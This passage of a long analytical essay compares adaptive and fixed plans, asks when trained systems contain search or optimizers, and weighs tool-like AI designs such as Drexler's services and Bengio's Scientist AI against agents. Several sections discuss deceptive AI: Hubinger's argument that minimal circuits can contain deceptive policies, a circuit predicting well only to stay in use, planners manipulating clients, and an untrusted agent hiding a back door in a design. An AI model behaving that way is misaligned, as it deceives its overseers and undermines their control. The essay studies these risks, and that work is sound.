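| Choosing options with diminishing returns, independent outcomes and a limit such as a cap on their number | Exactly *e*/(*e* − 1), about 1.58 | Asadpour and Nazerzadeh |
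| Probing, with diminishing returns | Exactly 2 | Bradac and colleagues |
| Probing, counting matched pairs | At most 4 | Bradac and colleagues |
| Probing, with any scoring rule | No limit | Gupta and colleagues |

These figures are for the worst instance of each problem, and the ratio may be much smaller in other instances. For the problems with small gaps, a planner who never looks at a result can still get 25, 50 or 63 per cent of the best possible value, depending on the problem.

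### What makes the gap large

Gupta and colleagues show that the gap has no limit, using an example close to the funder's problem but with a different scoring rule. Suppose a machine needs 100 different parts. Each candidate for a part works with probability one half, the builder can run 400 tests, and the machine is worth nothing unless every part works. The best fixed plan tests four candidates for each part. Each part then has a 15/16 chance of success, but the chance that all 100 succeed is about 0.16 per cent. A builder who tests candidates for one part until one works, then moves to the next, needs 200 tests on average and almost never needs more than 400. Adapting multiplies the chance of success by more than 600. With 200 parts and 800 tests, the factor would be about 400,000.

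Both the funder and the builder keep trying until something works, then move on. Compared with a fixed plan, this gets the funder about 1.5 times as much value and the builder hundreds of times as much, because the two problems are scored differently. A fixed plan hedges by spreading spare attempts over everything that might fail. This wastes some attempts, but the funder still collects most of the value because each success counts separately. The builder's result depends on every part, so one failure loses everything.

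Hedging also fails when one observation reveals what to do next. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the gap between the best adaptive policy and the best fixed plan can be arbitrarily large when outcomes depend on each other. Suppose a safe has 10,000 possible codes and allows one attempt, and the right code is on a note in a drawer. A fixed plan has to name a code in advance, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the safe. A policy of reading the note and entering that code always works. The gap can also be arbitrarily large when extra choices can lower the score, because a fixed plan then can't include spares without risking a lower score.

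Branching makes it hard for a fixed plan to hedge, even when outcomes are independent. One example from Gupta and colleagues is like a research programme with ten stages that splits in ten directions at each. Every direction has a 1 in 10 chance of being promising, and the score is the number of promising directions along the best single line from start to finish. The team can test only the directions that lead off one line, 100 tests in all. An adaptive team tests all ten directions at the first stage, follows a promising one if there is one, and repeats this at each stage, scoring about 6.5 on average. A fixed plan has to choose its line before any results come in, and scores at most 2 on average.

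This gap grows slowly with the size of the problem, roughly as the logarithm of the number of possible tests. *Submodular Norms with Applications To Online Facility Location and Stochastic Probing* (2023) proves a logarithmic upper limit on the gap for a wide class of scores that treat all the tested items alike. The gap can grow faster if the planner is restricted in which items it may keep, as well as which ones it may test. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs such a problem with *n* items, where the gap is at least proportional to (log *n* / log log *n*)<sup>2</sup>.

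Hard open-ended problems seem likely to have large gaps between the best adaptive plan and the best fixed one. A new kind of aircraft needs every critical part to work, and a wind tunnel result changes which design is worth testing next. The proofs of small gaps also assume that the planner knows every probability in advance and that one outcome reveals nothing about another. Neither is true in research, where people run experiments largely to learn about the ones they haven't run. But raising money for a charity is closer to the funder's problem, because many donors each give a little and one refusal hardly matters. A fixed list of people to write to may do nearly as well as a campaign that reacts to every reply.

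### Adapting without optimizing

A large gap shows that the best solution reacts to events, but not that it searches or compares anything. For example, the policy for the safe copies a number from a note, and the builder's policy is a loop with one test that a clerk could follow without understanding the machine.

Dean and colleagues give an example where the best policy is a short rule but the equivalent decision tree is enormous. A large bag has a capacity measured in whole units, and the packer has equal numbers of two types of item, all of the same value. Item sizes are random, odd for type A and even for type B apart from a few small sizes. For suitable probabilities, the best policy is to pack a type A item when the remaining space is odd and a type B item when it is even. For 100 items, a decision tree with a response to every sequence of sizes would have at least 10<sup>29</sup> endpoints.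 A plan that can't list every contingency therefore doesn't necessarily need a search, since a one-line rule may cover them all.

A policy that optimizes at every step can also have a weaker guarantee than a fixed plan. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh studied a policy that looks at the results so far and takes the remaining option with the highest expected gain. When the only limit is a cap on the number of choices, the policy is guaranteed about 63 per cent of the best possible value. Under the more general limits they allow, its guarantee drops to half, while a carefully computed fixed plan is still guaranteed about 63 per cent. If the optimizer in a solution looks only one step ahead, it can commit to choices that a good planner would have avoided.

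Some problems may have no short rule for making the best choices. Dean and colleagues point out that the best policy for their knapsack problem can be very complicated, and that it isn't clear whether it can always be written down in a reasonable amount of space. In such cases, the solution has to work out its choices as it goes or use an approximate rule. Which does better depends on how much of the work can be done in advance.

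### Delegating or asking for advice

When adapting works better than a fixed plan, the asker still has to decide who should adapt. The economist Wouter Dessein modelled this choice in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A company owner, for example, has to make a decision that depends on facts only a manager knows, and the manager would prefer a somewhat different decision. The owner can ask for advice and then decide, or let the manager decide. Dessein found that the owner does better by letting the manager decide, as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to the owner's uncertainty about those facts.

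The standard textbook version of the model gives exact numbers. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The manager knows the right figure and always wants to spend 10 more. The owner's loss is the square of the error. If the manager decides, the budget is always 10 too high.

Advice does worse, because if the owner believed precise reports, the manager would add 10 to every figure. Both sides can rely only on vague reports, in this case "below 30" and "above 30", after which the owner chooses 15 or 65. The cutoff is 30 because when the right figure is exactly 30, the manager would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then about 17.6, compared with about 28.9 if the owner ignored the manager and always chose 50.

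If the manager wants 25 or more above the right figure, no informative report is possible, but handing over the decision still beats guessing as long as the difference is below 28.9. If the budget could lie anywhere from 0 to 200, all these limits would double, so an owner who knows less should accept a manager whose aims differ more from the owner's. Foerster and Habermacher describe the general trade-off as losing information versus losing control.

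Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. But whether delegating is better than asking for advice depends on how the advice reaches the principal. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who receives a junior official's reports through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the reports, which can make the junior more willing to reveal information, and for some differences in aims the minister then does better to listen than to delegate. In some models where advisers must spend effort to learn the facts, asking for advice is better than delegating when the two parties' aims are close.

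Dessein's result depends on the adviser having a stake in the decision and slanting the report to serve it. A tool in Karnofsky's sense has no preference about what its user does next, so the user loses no information by asking it, and the remaining reasons to delegate are to save time and the effort of asking. If the system does have aims of its own, Dessein's condition applies. The asker knows least about open-ended problems, so for these, uncomfortably, delegation is the better choice in the model even when the system's aims differ noticeably from the asker's. But the manager in the model only ever overspends by a fixed amount. The model doesn't cover a delegate that could do unlimited damage, or use its authority to gain more.

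### How the forecast has held up

Gwern predicted that people would choose agents over tools unless the agents were considerably worse, though he allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow adoption. Companies now sell language-model agents, so the commercial part of his prediction has come true. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same reasons as Gwern: users want agents, and building them makes business sense.

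The claim that agents would also be more intelligent has a more mixed record. Language models get much of their knowledge from predicting a huge amount of text, without choosing that text or acting on anything while they learn from it. That looks like a success for the kind of training Gwern expected to fall behind. In a later note to the essay, Gwern replies that the text was written by people, who are agents, so a model that learns to predict it learns to imitate agents. This explains why it proved easy to turn language models into agents, but it also means that a system can learn a great deal about acting without acting itself.

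Barak and Talgam-Cohen use AI agents as an example of adaptivity that may not be worth the time and money. Each prompt, and each tool use it triggers, adds to both, while another round of checking and refinement often helps only a little. One way to use less of both is to let the agent work for a while and then stop for a person to look at the results. If the task resembles the search for the faulty version, even one such stop can provide most of the benefit of adapting. If it resembles the machine with 100 parts, the agent needs to see each test result before it chooses the next test, and waiting for a person to approve every test could take longer than the testing itself.

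## When a program that searches beats stored answers

An adaptive policy can search for each step at run time or apply an answer that its designers worked out beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues ask when each approach works better. They write about trained neural networks, but most of their reasoning applies to any process that selects solutions by how well they perform.

### Spending effort before delivery or during use

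Finding a good policy means ruling out bad ones. Hubinger and colleagues measure this in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. They suppose that guaranteeing any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Those bits can come from training, which can select a finely tuned policy, or from the policy itself, which can select among actions while it runs.

A few rules stored during training are enough for tic-tac-toe, but in chess and Go a player constantly meets new positions. A search only has to find a good move for the current position, while a stored rule has to work in every position it covers.

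Hubinger and colleagues put this trade-off into a small model. An environment contains *N* distinct situations, and training has *P* bits of effort to spend. Training can use *f*(*x*) of them to build a search that supplies *x* bits in whatever situation comes up, and it divides the rest equally among the situations. Each situation then receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

and training picks the *x* that makes this largest. The model leaves *f* open. Suppose that *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000. The best *x* is then *N*/2, up to a maximum of 100, at which point the search has used the whole budget.

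| Situations (*N*) | Best *x* | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The search adds a quarter of a bit with one situation but doubles the total with 200, where the best design stores no answers.

This result depends on each situation needing a completely different policy. If the 200 situations fall into ten kinds and one policy serves each kind, *N* is 10, and searching raises the total only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the value of *N* depends on how finely someone divides the environment.

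They also assume that *f* does not depend on *N*, because a search method looks much the same wherever it runs. They expect this to hold only roughly. If *f* grew in proportion to the number of situations, say *f*(*x*) = *Nx*²/20, the best *x* would be 10 for any *N*. With 200 situations, the search would then add 10 per cent to the total instead of doubling it.

The choice of *x*² also matters, because it means a weak search takes almost no bits. Suppose instead that any search needs 2,000 bits before it starts to work. With 20 situations, the best design that includes a search gets 405 bits per situation, and storing everything gets 500. With 200 situations, the search still wins, by about 89 to 50. So the model gives a good reason to expect search in very varied environments, but it doesn't determine how varied an environment has to be for search to win.

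### Short programs and fast programs

Search can also beat stored answers when there is only one situation, if the selection process favours short programs. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a single long maze. Storing a route with 10,000 left-or-right choices takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, and a program that can solve any maze can be shorter than that. Such a process might therefore produce a general maze solver from only one maze. This wouldn't work for reproducing random labels, because they have no pattern for a short program to use.

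However, a short, general program doesn't have to search. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, without comparing routes. The walker's route may be longer than necessary, so a search is better only if the length of the route matters.

Short programs can also be extremely slow. The 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. Bogosort is probably about the shortest sorting program, and it needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten items.

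The essay argues that this matters for neural networks because gradient descent, which trains them by many small adjustments, works within a fixed limit on computation. Its example is a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better stored policy. The essay makes an exception for mazes that change at random, because they have few regularities for a stored policy to exploit. It also acknowledges that training may produce networks that steer towards a target, as a thermostat does, without comparing candidates.

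Wentworth replied that search would still win because some rules of thumb help with almost any problem and because searches can break a problem into smaller searches. But the essay uses "search" to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best, while Wentworth uses it to mean any general method of solving problems. A mathematician who works mainly by analogy and tests a few dozen ideas is searching in Wentworth's sense, but hardly at all in the essay's. The argument about a fixed budget is convincing against searches that try millions of options, but much weaker against searches like the mathematician's.

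Hubinger and colleagues describe another obstacle to search besides penalties on running time. Training by small adjustments has to be able to reach the search algorithm, so nearly every change along the way must improve performance, and half a search algorithm may be useless. Larger networks and networks that can store intermediate results make search easier to reach. This obstacle only limits what training will find. A programmer can write a complete search algorithm directly, so a solution that training can't reach may still be the best one.

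### The smallest circuit

Hubinger and colleagues take the penalty on running time to its limit by considering Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Every gate adds to a circuit's size, so the smallest circuit that solves a problem has no room for wasted work. They conjecture that neither this circuit nor the one with the fewest layers can be a learned optimizer, though they call the conjecture speculative.

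The idea goes back to 2018, when Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the smallest circuit for a problem could have harmful aims of its own. Suppose a circuit predicts the weather well only because it has worked out that good predictions will keep it in use. A smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict the weather. This is a reason to doubt that the smallest circuit would have hidden motives, but it might still search by comparing possible weather patterns. The later conjecture therefore goes much further than Christiano's question suggested.

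If "optimizer" is defined broadly, the conjecture is false for an uninteresting reason. Even the smallest circuit that finds the largest of 1,000 numbers has to compare them somehow, so it counts as an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition exists, and without one it is hard to say what would prove or refute the conjecture.

Hubinger's follow-up, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), gives a conditional answer to Christiano's question. Suppose the fastest way to handle some set of tasks is to learn a good policy for each one and then run it, and that the learning produces a deceptive policy for one of the tasks. If the whole set is combined into a single task, the smallest circuit that solves it contains the learner, and therefore sometimes runs the deceptive policy. The argument works because the fastest way to search for a program does not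 usually find the fastest program, since finding that program can take more time than running it would save.

A commenter noticed that the proof works for any property of a circuit, not only deception. If the property is "contains an optimizer", the proof shows that a set of tasks whose smallest circuit contains an optimizer can be turned into a single task whose smallest circuit also contains one. This is a modest step, so the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that learning is sometimes the fastest method.

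Hubinger defends the premise by arguing that a table of answers grows with every task it has to cover, while a learner stays the same size. If each answer takes 1,000 gates and the learner takes a million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. One commenter objected that people use machine learning only because they don't know how to write the direct program, which would be faster still. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. He argued that with enough functions, a method that repeatedly steps downhill is hard to beat. The commenter agreed that a table would lose, but still expected good rules of thumb to beat learning.

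The example of the bowl supports Hubinger's view, although it doesn't prove the premise. The circuit receives the function only when someone uses the circuit, so it has to do some of the computation then, and no formula gives the lowest point of every bowl-shaped function. Christiano's question still seems to be open. The December 2022 review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* still presents it as a conjecture that minimal programs are not deceptive. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, from the same year, points out that penalties on running time are much weaker if a model can store the result of its reasoning and look it up later, because the penalty then applies to the reasoning only once.

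### Problems that engineers can solve in advance

Some bowl-shaped functions, including those built from squares, have a formula for their lowest point. Control engineers use such formulas to finish the optimizing before they deliver a controller. Suppose a boat drifts off its line, and each minute the helmsman can move it back by any distance. The penalty for each minute is the square of the boat's distance from the line plus the square of the correction. The total penalty is smallest if the helmsman corrects 0.618 of the current distance every minute.

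This is a small case of the linear-quadratic regulator. In larger systems, the single number becomes a grid of numbers, but the controller still only multiplies. Random gusts don't change the 0.618, as long as they are independent and average to zero. Under a fixed plan, the gusts would push the boat further and further off course, so the benefit of adapting grows without limit over time. But the best adaptive policy doesn't compare alternatives, so it is an optimizer only in the weak sense that a thermostat is one.

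If the helmsman can move the boat by at most one metre a minute, the best policy needs three rules. Within 1.618 metres of the line, the helmsman corrects 0.618 of the distance. The other two rules cover positions farther out, one for each side, and both move the boat a full metre back. Real machines have many such limits, and engineers often handle them with model predictive control. At every step, the controller predicts the next several steps, computes the best sequence of actions, carries out the first action and starts again. This run-time optimization may take too long on a fast machine with a cheap processor.

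Explicit model predictive control does the optimizing in advance for every possible state. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) credits the idea to Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) explains that, for linear systems with squared costs, the result is a table of regions, each with its own simple formula. The controller finds the region that contains the current state and applies that region's formula.

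The problem is the size of the table, which Jiang, Oravec and colleagues computed in *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) for a line of vehicles connected by springs and dampers.

| Vehicles | Steps planned ahead | Regions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 58 | 14 kB |
| 1 | 20 | 84 | 40 kB |
| 1 | 50 | 144 | 169 kB |
| 2 | 10 | 2,244 | 877 kB |
| 3 | 10 | 4,247 | 2,324 kB |

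Planning five times further ahead multiplies the number of regions by about 2.5, while adding a second vehicle multiplies it by nearly 40. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (2025) still describes this growth as the method's main challenge.

A smaller table is sometimes good enough. In *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021), a controller that planned two steps ahead needed 13 regions and about half of the chip's permanent memory. Planning three steps ahead took 59 regions and 92 per cent of the memory, and longer plans didn't fit. The two controllers that fit performed almost equally well.

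When the table is too big, engineers have alternatives to full optimization at run time. Karg and Lucia replace the table with a neural network, which can represent exponentially more regions as it gains layers while its memory grows only linearly. The network compresses a complicated policy without doing any search, so compression alone doesn't always lead to an optimizer. Jiang and colleagues combine stored answers with computation at run time. They break the problem into small pieces and store the solution to each in advance, which takes 432 regions and 287 kB for any number of vehicles. At each step, the controller fits the pieces together over several rounds. The answers are slightly worse than the best possible ones, but the method scales to hundreds of vehicles.

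### When the best answers can't be both short and quick

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) proves that some decision problems with short descriptions have optimal policies far too large to write down, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs such problems from a well-known type of puzzle that asks whether some set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a long list of conditions. A small circuit can represent the rules because checking a set of choices is easy, but representing the best policy is as hard as solving the puzzle.

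This only partly supports putting a search in the solution. Liberatore counts any circuit that turns a situation into an action as a policy, including circuits that search, so his result rules out small, fast searches along with small tables. The remaining option is a short program that tries everything, which is far too slow. With 100 yes-or-no choices, it might have to check 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A solution that must be both short and fast has to settle for less than the best score, and these theorems don't establish whether a partial search or a good set of rules would score higher.

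Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar gap for the function that gives the value of each action. In their examples, a small circuit of fixed depth can represent the rules, but one that represents the values would have to be exponentially large. But a policy may not need the values. For example, a chess player with only one legal move knows the best move without knowing who will win. Feng and Zhong construct a second class of problems in which the rules and the best policy are both simple and only the values are hard to compute.

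Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a general way to think about such limits in 1995. They defined a program as bounded optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine does better in the same environment. Suppose a machine has one second to sort each letter that arrives. Stored rules take 0.1 seconds and get 90 per cent of letters right, while a search through possible readings of the address takes 3 seconds and gets 99 per cent right. The rules are better on this machine because the search never finishes in time. On a machine ten times faster, the search takes 0.3 seconds and is the better choice. The best program may combine them, using the rules for clear handwriting and the search for the rest.

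The best solution therefore depends partly on the machine. Faster computers make more searches feasible, but they also allow more precomputation, so they don't always favour search.

### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-stage goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This model gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.

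The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever sometimes jams, and the agent can reach its goal either by pressing a red button and then having the lever work at most 50 times in 100 tries, or by pressing a green button and then having it work more than 50 times. A competent agent will press the button for the likelier result. Repeating the question with thresholds other than 50 shows where the agent switches buttons. If it switches at about 70, the lever works about 70 per cent of the time.

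The estimate improves as the goals get longer. If an agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 stages, the recovered probabilities are off by at most about 7.5 percentage points. If it does so on goals with up to 1,001 stages, they are off by at most about 2.4. In experiments on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

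Two later papers relax the assumptions. Richens and colleagues consider only agents that observe everything and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions, but the proof covers agents that act at random only if they reach more than half of the best possible success rate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average. He shows that an agent that sees only part of its surroundings must remember enough to tell apart histories with different likely futures.

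None of this proves that a capable solution contains a search. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not what the agent uses the model for. An enormous table listing the best action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem, because someone could query it in the same way and recover the same probabilities, even though using the table involves no planning.

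The theorems also imply little about solutions with a single goal. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment, and Nayebi stresses that an agent has to represent only what its tasks test. The boat's controller has a long-running goal, but only one. Its single number, 0.618, would suit many different boats, so nobody could work out from it how this boat responds to the helm.

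The theorems strengthen the argument from compression for solutions that must handle many goals. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages, so a table with an entry for each one soon becomes impossible to store. A capable general solution has to encode a model anyway, and a model plus a short planning routine can produce an answer for any of those goals. In the terms of Hubinger's toy model, *N* becomes enormous and *f* becomes easy to obtain. Planning this way can still be too slow to use, and training a network on enough goals might produce some other compact form. But an optimizer is most likely when someone requests a system that can pursue any goal its owner later chooses. Someone who wants one disease cured doesn't need that generality, and can ask for separate, narrower programs for each part of the work.

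## The case for strong solutions made of bounded tools

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a growing collection of narrow AI services, each of which does a particular task, such as translating documents or designing machine parts. Drexler thinks these services could eventually provide everything people want from advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky proposed tool-like AI in 2012, but Drexler claims more for his services. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could grow whenever someone needed an ability it lacked. He concludes that a single general agent would offer no compelling extra value.

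### Tasks with budgets and end points

A service in Drexler's model has a bounded task, meaning it must deliver a particular result with limited resources by a certain time. Suppose a health agency wants to cure a disease. One service predicts the shape of a protein that the disease depends on, another proposes molecules that might block the protein, a third estimates which molecules are toxic, and a fourth drafts a clinical trial. If no service can handle some step, the agency asks a development service to build one that can, which is another bounded task. The toxicity service scores well when its estimates are right, whether or not anyone cures the disease.

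In this model, then, a large goal does not need a single system pursuing it. Somebody has to notice that a trial has failed and decide what to try next, but the agency's staff can do that, with services to suggest options. The open-ended part of the request therefore stays with the people who made it. The staff and their tools together are a strong optimizer, but the drug they develop is a static solution.

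Budgets and end points also remove some of the reasons for building an agent. A planner asked for a million paperclips could keep adding spare factories, but if it has £50,000 and a Friday deadline, most of its good plans will be orders from suppliers. However, agents have become cheap, and these limits don't rule out an agent that fits within them.

Drexler accepts that a planner scored on final results would gain by manipulating its clients, as in the story about the pony, and he suggests scoring each plan by what would happen if the client carried it out. Suppose plan A would work 90 per cent of the time but only 20 per cent of clients would accept it, while plan B would work 60 per cent of the time but is described so flatteringly that 95 per cent would accept it. Plan B wins on final results, by 57 per cent to 18, but plan A wins on Drexler's score, by 90 to 60. The planner can also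 return several plans with their likely costs, benefits and risks, so that people can compare them before acting. But the best plan by Drexler's score could still be to build an agent.

Drexler argues that strong optimization can also make a system narrower. The more accurate engineers make a translation program of a fixed size, the less capacity it has for anything except translation. The program may still need broad knowledge of the world. To translate "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" into French, for example, it must work out which object is too big, because French uses a different word for "it" in each case. Drexler argues that this broad knowledge doesn't broaden the task. The distinction between knowledge and task matters more now than it did in 2019, because companies build many different services on one general language model. Such a model can both plan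 and translate, so the task stays bounded mainly because of how people use the model.

### Short-term tools and human strategy

Drexler expects people to keep making the strategic decisions. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people would lose little by doing so. They classify work by how soon someone can judge it. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but nobody can be confident about a company's strategy until the company has followed it for years. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful for work like bridge design. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

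Their main reason is that the distant future is hard to predict, however clever the forecaster. Elaborate computer models beat rules of thumb at forecasting the weather a few days ahead, but the advantage shrinks with time and eventually disappears. If business and politics are similar, an AI system with superhuman foresight would get little advantage from it over ten years. Training is also harder over long horizons. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end and the reward comes only after 50 steps, a learner will reach the reward in about one attempt in 200.

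Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Doctors score about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees score about 0.85 above, although the company heads earn three times as much. This is weak evidence that cognitive skill matters less for long-term decisions. But the scores of company heads rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 above average at 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 at 25 to 249. The comparison also covers only the range of human ability.

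A better argument is that people may be unable to check the best strategies. If an AI adviser suggests selling a product at a loss to gain market share, managers can see why that could work and whether it is working. But the best long-term strategy might resemble a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies, and the company would have to follow it blindly for years.

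Unpredictability is also a reason to revise the strategy often, but it doesn't follow that a person should do the revising. As Gwern's example of high-frequency trading showed, people are quick enough only when decisions are rare and can be made slowly.

Barak and Edelman count self-driving cars and share-trading programs as short-term AI. They accept that good solutions contain optimizers, and their argument is about how far ahead those optimizers have to plan. When they wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, had had little success outside games. In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that public models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Such tasks are still far shorter than ones that take years, but Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*,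 expect AI systems to need more initiative as tasks get longer.

A commenter under the essay objected that science also depends on long-term strategy. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. The proof was easy to recognize as a success, but when Hamilton proposed the outline, it was not at all clear that it would be useful.

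### A system that estimates probabilities

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build an AI system with broad knowledge and no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, named the design Scientist AI. A user gives it a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and it returns the probability that *Y* is correct. One part of the system, the world model, proposes theories that would explain the available data. Another part, the inference machine, combines the predictions of those theories:

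P(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> P(*T* | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

Each theory *T* gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. Suppose a theory with a weight of 70 per cent gives a new drug a 5 per cent chance of damaging the liver, and a rival theory with a weight of 30 per cent gives it a 60 per cent chance. The weighted average is 21.5 per cent. A system that used only the likelier theory would estimate 5 per cent, which is much too confident.

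In research, the Scientist AI would also suggest experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment gains no information if both predict the same result, and one bit if they predict opposite results with certainty, because the result then rules one of them out. A separate network would propose experiments, favouring those with a higher expected information gain, and people would choose among them and carry them out. The results would change the weights of the theories, and the cycle would repeat.

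The Scientist AI design doesn't rule out agents. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could turn the system into one by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, doing it, and reporting what happened. They also propose using the system to investigate whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. They think researchers could trust a system without goals to do this, whereas an untrusted agent might hide a back door in a design it produced. They allow that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a hostile one.

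Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of the predictor. The training never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have in the world. They also argue that serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, which few of the possible predictors would give. The result has the form

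P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but they don't measure them on a working system.

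The proof doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor. In this design, separate code called the scaffold takes any actions a task requires. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences. A full system of this kind would therefore contain an optimizer, but outside the predictor, the part that knows the most. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit that Bengio founded, proposes experiments to test the assumptions and says that agentic extensions are being researched. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system, so nobody can yet compare it with an agent on the same research problem.

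### Answers that are predictions or calculations

Existing systems already give excellent static answers to some hard scientific questions. The best-known example Bengio and colleagues give of progress without an agent is protein folding, the problem of how a chain of amino acids arranges itself in space. In a 2020 blind test, entrants received sequences whose structures laboratories had worked out but not published. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicted the path of the chain with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

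AlphaFold predicts a list of coordinates for a protein's atoms. The prediction doesn't affect how the protein folds, so there is nothing left to decide once the list is complete. AlphaFold mostly evaluates a function learned during training. It usually finishes with a small optimization that moves overlapping atoms apart and hardly affects accuracy.

Weather forecasting is similar. GraphCast, another Google DeepMind system, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. It repeats this 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In a 2023 evaluation, it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. A forecast is a table of numbers, and issuing it has no effect on the weather. Running the same function on new data is enough to provide the new forecast people need every few hours, because nothing has to choose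 between forecasts. The service as a whole does contain an optimizer. GraphCast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which weather centres produce by adjusting a guess until it fits the observations as well as possible.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tests AI systems on calculations in theoretical physics. Its 50 problems come from experts, who were asked for the hardest ones they could find in their own fields with a known but unpublished answer that nobody could guess. Most of the problems extend an existing result by known techniques, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. One asks for the "Page time" of a certain black hole, roughly the moment when its radiation starts to give back information. An expert would find a paper on the same question in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four and solve them numerically.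 Someone who co-wrote that paper needed about a day to do this.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of $2.33 each, and 46 when it couldn't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the physicists found mistakes in their own solutions. The one problem it failed with web search was to find the equation behind a given curve, and none of the five systems tested solved it.

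The answers in TheoPhysEval are numbers, so they contain no optimizer, but the system that found them was an agent. It searched for papers, wrote programs, ran them and acted on the results. The usual method for the black hole problem also includes a small search, which guesses a starting value, solves the equations and adjusts the guess until the solution fits at the far end. This is good evidence that hard research questions can have static solutions, but not that people can find them without agents. At less than $3 per problem, an agent also fits easily within the kind of budget that Drexler proposes. If a physicist asked for something that could also answer next year's questions, the best solution would probably be the agent.

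### From tools to agents

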